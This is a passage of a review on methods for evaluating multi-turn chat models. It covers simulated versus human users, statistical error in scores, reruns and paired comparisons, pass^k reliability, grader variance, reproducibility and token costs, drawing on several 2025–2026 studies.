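Averages also hide how much people differ. In 34 cases, two participants had worked with the same model on the same mathematics problem. Their ratings differed by more than a point in 55.9% of these pairs, and only one of them reached the correct answer in 35.3%. A simulator could therefore predict the average well and still predict individual users' results poorly.

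### Simulators trained on one person

Zhu and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with rewritten histories, built a separate simulator for each of five people as part of PALATE, their role-play benchmark. Each person had written about 1,000 messages in conversations with a fictional character. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the open model Qwen3.5-35B on each person's messages and held back some conversations for testing.

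In the test, the simulator received a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the person's next message. A language-model judge then compared the real and simulated messages and picked one as the person's. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated message half the time.

| Simulated user | Judge picked the simulated message (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B before training | 0.2 |
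| DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompted to play a user | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with a profile of the person | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B trained on the person | 56.1 |

Training made a large difference, and a written profile only a small one. The 56.1% doesn't make the simulator more human than the person, even though it is above one half. For one participant, the judge chose the simulated message 68% of the time, so it must have been wrong about how that participant writes.

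This test covers only single messages, each continuing from the person's real messages, so it has the same weakness as fixed-history scoring of assistants. In the benchmark itself, the simulator continues from its own messages, and small departures from the person's style could add up over a long conversation. All of its training data came from conversations with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, although it later talks to 16 different ones. The data don't show how these people would react to a model that behaves very differently.

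If the simulators are accurate, ranking models by an average can hide large differences between people. Qwen3-Max came first of the 16 models for one simulated person and 13th for another. However, these rankings depend on ratings from a personalized automated judge. When a person had rated two real answers differently, the judge put them in the right order only 61.3% of the time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no one has compared the full ranking with rankings by the five people themselves.

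### The right ranking from unrealistic users

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes two standards for simulated users. A simulated user has *concurrent validity* if it leads to the same results as real users, such as the same ranking of models, and *content validity* if its conversations resemble real ones. Researchers have mostly tested concurrent validity, for example with the correlations in SimulatorArena.

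A simulator can rank models correctly without matching their scores with real people if its unrealistic behavior helps every model equally. Suppose agent A is good at asking for missing details and agent B isn't, and A passes 60% of tasks with real people while B passes 50%. If a simulated user raises both pass rates by ten points, A still scores higher. But if the simulated user volunteers every detail at the start, A's skill no longer helps, and B might score 75% to A's 70%. Whether the simulator ranks models correctly therefore depends on which of its behaviors are unrealistic and how the models differ.

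To measure content validity, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots on topics from travel planning to mental health. They had a language model summarize what each user was trying to do, and gave each summary to seven simulators. The simulators were three ordinary models, each with two kinds of prompt, and UserLM-8B. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features. For features with categories, they used half the $L_1$ distance from the first section, so 0 means each category was equally common in both.

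| User | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM-8B | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, detailed persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
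| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted models gave much more praise than people did and told the chatbot more about their supposed lives. A detailed persona, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, made them disclose even more because they talked about the life story they had been given. By contrast, SimulatorArena's profiles helped, perhaps because they described how a real person had behaved rather than an invented person's background.

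UserLM-8B came closest to real users on most features, but it had an advantage because its training data and part of the test data both came from WildChat. On τ-bench, it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes spoke as if it were the customer service agent. Training on real messages seems to teach a model how people write in open conversation, but not how to carry out a detailed assignment. No simulator is an obvious choice for an evaluator who needs both.

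Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may overstate how well chatbots perform. They didn't measure whether the chatbot performed better with simulated users than with real people, so evidence for that has to come from other studies, such as the one at Carnegie Mellon.

Simulated users can also react for different reasons than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's opinion. Real users objected in 20.5% of their replies after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model objected 27.1% of the time in both situations. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 21% of the time if the assistant's position was correct and 49% if it was wrong, while people objected at similar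 rates (19% and 24%). A model that makes a false claim is therefore more likely to be corrected by this simulator than by a person. Three other simulators reacted to challenges and endorsements much as people did.

Common measures of simulator quality can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; not the Carnegie Mellon team) deliberately created ten faulty versions of a simulated user, including one that approved broken work and one that favored a particular agent. They applied the quality measures from three earlier studies, including SimulatorArena, and each set detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected the favoritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for those without faults.

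The team's own set of measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people designed the faults and the measures. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real work sessions is more informative. SimulatorArena's simulator agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, but a different simulator was closest to real users' behavior, both as a group and individually. The best simulator can therefore depend on which of these two standards is used, even on the same sessions.

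### When people need an answer

People may also get less out of a model than its test scores suggest. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial of medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

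When the models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants often left out important symptoms and didn't always follow the model's correct suggestions.

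The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated ones, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, at least 26 percentage points more often than people did. So the simulation reproduced part of the loss that occurs in conversation, but an evaluator who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped people. The models are now old, and better ones may ask for missing symptoms more reliably, which would improve the results with people but wouldn't make the simulated participants more realistic.

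In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar loss with exam questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

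The choice of model mattered less once people were involved. On their own, the two models were 25 percentage points apart. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves. It narrowed because users sometimes left out part of the question, which reduced the stronger model's advantage, and sometimes caught errors in the model's reasoning, which helped the weaker model more, since it made more errors.

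The results for single questions were hard to predict as well. The correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and its accuracy with users was about 0.45, while sampling noise alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher. Chang and colleagues then trained a simulated user on part of their data. The training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions the simulator hadn't seen. This is a good reason to collect human data even if most later tests use simulators, although the new data covered the same subjects and came from the same kind of participant.

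### Limits of trials with people

In most of these trials, participants pretended to have a problem. The Carnegie Mellon participant who played Daiki Johnson had no air purifier to return, and participants in the medical trial didn't have the symptoms they described. These trials therefore compare simulators with people following the same written instructions, and a customer with a real need might behave differently from both.

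It isn't clear whether models would do better or worse with real users than with participants following instructions. Someone who wants to exchange their own keyboard is unlikely to forget about it, while a participant can easily overlook a line in the instructions. Some of the user errors in *Lost in Simulation* may have happened this way, in which case agents would do better with real customers. But real customers may also be more upset, have their order number in another room or want something that no instruction covers. A patient in pain may describe symptoms worse than a healthy participant who can consult a text, or may describe them better because the patient can feel them.

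Paid participants also have a reason to finish quickly and little reason to care about the outcome. Chang and colleagues paid participants five dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer. Dou and colleagues let participants choose their own problem or document and had them answer questions about it before the conversation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which a participant had played the role carelessly or invented facts. This makes the data cleaner but probably removes some of the careless behavior that agents meet in practice. If so, the gap between simulators and people is larger than the study suggests.

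The samples are large enough for overall averages but not for much detail. With three conversations per task, the success rate for a single task can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The Carnegie Mellon participants all lived in the United States, and 89% mainly spoke English. Seshadri and colleagues covered more groups, but in Nigeria they had to recruit people through existing participants, so the people in that sample may resemble each other. Each team tested people with only one agent. The Carnegie Mellon team repeated part of the simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators ranked in nearly the same order, but the team had no human conversations with that agent to compare them with.

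Records of real conversations avoid the problem of assigned roles, because the users had their own reasons for writing. Liu and colleagues used such records for this reason, as did Huang. But nobody knows exactly what these users wanted or whether they got it, so the records can show how people behave but not how often a model succeeds. The records also show only how people responded to the models of the time, which for WildChat means 2023 and 2024.

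## Repeatability, statistical error and cost

Replaying recorded conversations fixes the user's words. This makes the test seem repeatable, which is partly why the method is popular, but the score can still change on a rerun, and a test with a different user might favor a different model. Live conversations vary more and cost more, especially when the users are people, so the evaluator has to decide how many to run.

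### What can stay the same

"Repeatable" can mean that the target model receives the same inputs each time. Fixed-history scoring guarantees this. User-turn replay guarantees it only for the opening message, because later inputs include the target model's own earlier answers, which vary between runs. In live interaction, the user's later messages vary as well.

Repeatability can also mean that a rerun produces the same score, which no method guarantees. Even with a fixed history, a model might make a booking on one run and ask an unnecessary question on the next, and a grader might judge the same answer differently. More scenarios or more runs make the score more stable.

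Repeatability can also mean that the conclusion holds with another user, for example that model A still beats model B when a different person or simulated user talks to them. In live interaction, an evaluator can test this by replacing the user. With fixed histories or replay, the evaluator would first have to record new conversations with other users, because a recorded test covers only the users in the recording, however consistent its scores are.

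### How much scores change between runs

Scores vary between runs even when there is no user. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve coding-agent set-ups on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Neither a simulated user nor a language-model grader contributed to these differences, because the tasks involved no user and automated tests graded the results. A two-point improvement in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a better agent.

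Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in any set-up, but it did change how well some agents performed. In one set-up, the pass rate of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the evaluator then tests something other than the behavior of interest.

The average score can stay stable across repeated runs even when individual pass/fail results change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated the same test five times with one model. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user persona, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Those 16 make up half of the benchmark, although the researchers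 describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of cases.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models play users with given personas, reports standard deviations of at most 2.0 points over three runs and concludes that its rankings are not just sampling noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Because all three runs used the same tasks, they also don't measure how much the scores would change with other tasks of the same kind.

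### More scenarios or more runs

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ scenarios $k$ times each and averages all the scores. If the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, the variance of that average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between scenarios, some of which are harder than others, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Miller derives this split for tests of language models. Running each scenario more times reduces only the second term, while adding scenarios reduces both.

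For pass-or-fail verdicts with an overall pass rate $p$, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of methods, the live tests had a pass rate of 36.5% on 200 cases. With one run per case, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.365 \times 0.635}{200}} \approx 0.067$$

The margin is 6.7 points, so the interval runs from 29.8% to 43.2%.

How much extra runs would help depends on how the variance divides between the two sources, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If each contributed half, an evaluator who could afford 1,000 conversations would do much better with new scenarios than with reruns:

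| Design | Conversations | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, one run each | 200 | 6.7 |
| 200 scenarios, five runs each | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 1,000 | 3.0 |

Under this assumption, no number of reruns could bring the margin for 200 scenarios below 4.7 points. Miller gives another example, in which the scenarios' pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

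For a fixed number of conversations, running each scenario once gives the smallest error in the average. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses this design, with one conversation of up to six turns for each pair of scenario and model. But with a single run, an evaluator can't tell whether a model that failed a scenario would pass it on the next attempt. Reruns also make sense when good scenarios are expensive to write, or when the evaluator cares about these specific scenarios.

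NIST, the US standards institute, calls performance on a benchmark's own questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider set of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. For benchmark accuracy, the formula omits the variance between scenarios, so in the example with equal variances, five runs would reduce the margin from 4.7 to 2.1 points.

If the grader scores every answer in a multi-turn test, two hundred conversations with ten answers each don't provide 2,000 independent results, because one early mistake can affect many later answers. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The standard error was about three times as large after he accounted for the related questions. An evaluator can avoid counting related answers as independent by calculating one score per conversation and treating the conversations as the sample.

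### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose a second model passes 65 of the same 200 cases, compared with 73 for the first, a difference of four percentage points. If the evaluator treats the results as two separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is 9.3 points, so the test seems uninformative.

A paired comparison instead uses the difference between the two models on each case. If $b$ cases pass only with the first model and $c$ only with the second, the margin is

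$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 6.2 points if the models disagree on 40 cases, but if they disagree on only eight it is 2.7 points, which is smaller than the four-point difference between them.

Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that both models share. What remains is often mostly randomness between runs, so reruns help more in a comparison than in estimating a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test with one run per problem can detect the difference. Either pairing or averaging over runs alone reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to 2–4 points.

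The same reasoning applies to multi-turn tests, but the benefit of pairing depends on the method. Fixed-history scoring gives both models exactly the same text to answer, while live interaction gives them only the same scenario. A simulated user may happen to give one model all the details at once and make the other ask for them, which adds noise that pairing can't remove. Repeated runs are therefore more useful in live tests.

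### Passing every time

A company that deploys a customer-service agent may care less about the average than about whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. For this purpose, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench. It is the chance that all of $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the evaluator has run task $i$ a total of $r$ times and $c_i$ of those runs passed, an unbiased estimate is

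$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only passes. If an agent passes six of eight runs of a task, the estimated chance that two runs both pass is 15/28, or about 54%. Squaring the 75% pass rate would give 56%, but this method gives slightly high estimates on average.

GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be far lower still, at about 2% ($0.61^8 \approx 0.02$). GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k, depending on how their failures are distributed across tasks.

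More recent models still pass some tasks in one run and fail them in another. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Kimi-K3 passed 73.8% of tasks on average. It passed 87.6% at least once in three runs and 58.8% all three times.

In a live test, pass^k also depends on how reliable the simulated user is. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated user's to 1, so much of the variation between runs probably came from the simulated user. If a simulated user made the task impossible in 12% of conversations, as annotators found in the retail part of τ²-Bench, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of about 36%, assuming independent errors ($0.88^8 \approx 0.36$). An evaluator should check the failed conversations for simulated-user errors before attributing a low pass^k to the agent.

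### Errors that more runs don't remove

Reruns average out random errors, but a grader that consistently prefers long answers will prefer them on every run. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured both kinds of error. He had four language models grade the same answers ten times each, with fixed model versions and a temperature of 0. Depending on the grader and the benchmark, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed between runs. (For graders that start at a higher temperature, lowering it can help. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.)

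For Ayyagari's main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, these changes mostly averaged out, and the same models ranked highest in all ten runs. Switching to another grader had a larger effect. Ayyagari used sources such as public rankings to list 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades matched 12 of these expectations on every run, but only eight held with every grader that judged the pair. Ten consistent runs with one grader would therefore have made some of the results look more reliable than they were.

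*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) explains that adding test cases reduces the error from sampling cases but not the error from the choice of grader, so the usual confidence interval narrows around a score that may be wrong. In the paper's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. For one safety benchmark, Messing estimated that using three graders and three versions of the prompt would cut the error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader and one prompt. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

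The choice of simulated user adds variance in the same way. If an evaluator averages over $q$ simulated users whose scores have variance $\sigma_u^2$, the formula gains a term of roughly $\sigma_u^2/q$. With a single simulated user, adding scenarios does not reduce this term.

The choice of simulated user can be the largest source of error. Across Jain and Sandhu's seven simulated users, the same agent's pass rate had a standard deviation of about 5 points, or about 3 without the weakest user. The standard error from their sample of 375 tasks was about 2 points. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and ran four simulated users three times each. The average pass rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The true gap between these two may be smaller than 9 points, because scores with each varied by more than 3 points between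 runs and theirs is the largest of the six pairwise differences among the four users.

Standard deviations can make such effects sound small. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark for agents that use tools, the same agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and 44.5 with GPT-5. A gap of that size between two agents might well lead a developer to choose one over the other, but the paper gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points across simulated users and calls it minimal.

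These three studies show that an agent's score depends on the user, but each tested only one agent, so they cannot show whether the ranking of agents does too. In Chen and colleagues' model-swap test, the ranking of the four target models stayed the same. A finding that model A passes more often than model B may therefore be more likely to hold with another user than a finding that model A passes 75% of tasks.

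People also differ from each other, so repeating a trial with new participants won't produce identical results either. In document writing, Dou and colleagues found 186 cases in which two people had used the same model for the same topic. The two people's ratings differed in 78.5% of those cases, and by more than a point in 41.9%. To allow for such differences, Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users against the level of agreement between separate groups of people.

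Flawed scenarios are another source of error that reruns don't remove, because more runs make a score more precise without changing what it measures. When Chen and colleagues had people check 100 TurnFlow scenarios, 87 met all three of their quality criteria.

### Models that change or disappear

Many simulated users and graders are hosted by companies that can update or withdraw them. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as graders, but the older one became unavailable during the study. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic retired in October 2025. Once a simulated user is withdrawn, nobody can test a new target model under the same conditions as the earlier ones.

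An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing an open-weight model as the simulated user and keeping a copy. If the simulated user has to be replaced, the evaluator can measure how far scores shift by running the old and new ones on the same target models while both are available. Fixed histories and replay have an advantage here because recordings last longer than hosted models, but if the grader is withdrawn, new scores may still not be comparable with old ones.

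Benchmarks also change. Chen and colleagues replaced some of TurnFlow's scenarios for its public release but kept the total at 490, so readers can't tell from the count which version produced a score.

Common standards for reporting such details are still new. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, the institute described consistent practices for reproducibility as only beginning to emerge. For a multi-turn test, others need at least the following to repeat the work or check it:

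- **Prompts and scenarios**, including the simulated user's hidden instructions and the grader's criteria.
- **Exact versions and settings** of the target model, simulated user, grader and test software.
- **Random seeds**, the numbers that start a program's random choices. A seed can reproduce the order of topics in a test like EvolIF, but it may not reproduce the output of a hosted model.
- **All transcripts and individual verdicts**, with the number of runs per scenario.

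Transcripts are especially valuable in live tests because the conversations can't be recreated exactly. Other researchers can use them to apply a new grader, compare models case by case or look for errors by the simulated user.

Jain and Sandhu show how much detail repeatability can require. They name the exact version of the benchmark's code and list their two changes to it. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user without extended reasoning because their software didn't pass on the setting. Without that note, readers might assume its results reflect what the model can do with extended reasoning.

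### Counting tokens

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. They charge separately for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. Suppose a conversation has $T$ answers and every message is $m$ tokens long.

Before answer $t$, the target model reads $t$ user messages and $t-1$ of the earlier answers, which makes $2t-1$ messages. Fixed-history scoring of the last answer therefore requires it to read $(2T-1)m$ tokens and write $m$. Under replay, it writes every answer and rereads the growing history each time:

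$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2t-1)m = T^2m \text{ tokens read}, \qquad Tm \text{ tokens written}$$

In a live test, the target model does the same amount of work as under replay. If the opening message comes from the scenario, the simulated user writes the other $T-1$ messages. Before its message at turn $t$, it reads the $2(t-1)$ messages so far, which adds

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}2(t-1)m = T(T-1)m \text{ tokens read}, \qquad (T-1)m \text{ tokens written}$$

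With ten answers and 300 tokens per message, the totals are:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history scoring, last answer only | 5,700 | 300 |
| User-turn replay | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Live interaction, simulated user | 57,000 | 5,700 |

Here, the target model reads a tenth as many tokens under fixed-history scoring as in live interaction, because the evaluator tests only one turn and gets only one answer to grade. If the evaluator used fixed histories to test all ten turns, the target model would read 30,000 tokens, the same number as under replay.

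The formulas leave out several costs. The target model and the simulated user process their instructions again before every message, so instructions of 2,000 tokens would add 20,000 input tokens for the target model over ten answers. Reasoning adds output tokens, and tool calls add both input and output tokens. A grader that reads the whole conversation once adds 6,000 input tokens, but one that judges each answer separately, with the history up to that point, adds 33,000. The formulas also leave out caching, which can make input much cheaper by letting the provider reuse its processing of earlier messages.

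Jain and Sandhu's simulated users read between about 26,000 and 58,000 tokens per conversation on average. Most wrote between 450 and 2,000, but Qwen3.6 35B, which reasoned before it replied, wrote about 7,500.

### What evaluations have cost

In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user per retail task, or about $70 for one run of all 115 tasks. They put the cost of one run at around $200, which would be about right for three runs at these prices. Most of the agent's cost came from processing input, mainly because its instructions were long.

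Simulated users have since become cheaper. Those in Jain and Sandhu's study cost between $0.0063 and $0.1841 per conversation, or about $2 to $69 for all 375 tasks. As a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much as Gemma 31B but followed its instructions less often. These figures exclude the cost of the agent, which may be higher.

Human participants cost much more than simulated users. Dou and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour and spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations, or $11 each. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average. They put the cost of their simulated users at less than 3% of that, or at most about 33 cents per conversation. Seshadri and colleagues used shorter customer-service tasks and expected people to finish four in 35 to 40 minutes.

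Halving the 6.7-point margin from the worked example would take 800 cases instead of 200. At Dou and colleagues' prices, that would cost about $8,800 with people and less than $270 with a simulated user. The larger simulated test would give a precise estimate of how the model does with that simulated user, but the extra conversations wouldn't correct for any difference between the simulated user and people.

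The table compares the four methods, using the token counts for ten answers of 300 tokens each.

| Method | Validity | Repeatability | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history scoring | High for the next answer in a chosen situation, lower for whole conversations because the earlier answers come from another source | Identical inputs, but answers and grades can vary. Testing another user requires new recordings | 5,700 tokens read, for one graded answer |
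| User-turn replay | The target model continues from its own answers, but user messages may no longer fit | Identical user messages, but histories vary. Testing another user requires new recordings | 30,000 tokens read |
| Live interaction, simulated user | The user responds to each answer, but may break its instructions or behave unlike people | Only the scenario and settings stay the same. Reruns and changes of user are easy while the models remain available | 57,000 tokens read |
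| Live interaction, person | Closest to real use, especially if the person has a real need | Hardest to repeat, because people differ. A new group can show whether the conclusion holds | 30,000 tokens read by the target model, plus about $11 in Dou and colleagues' study |
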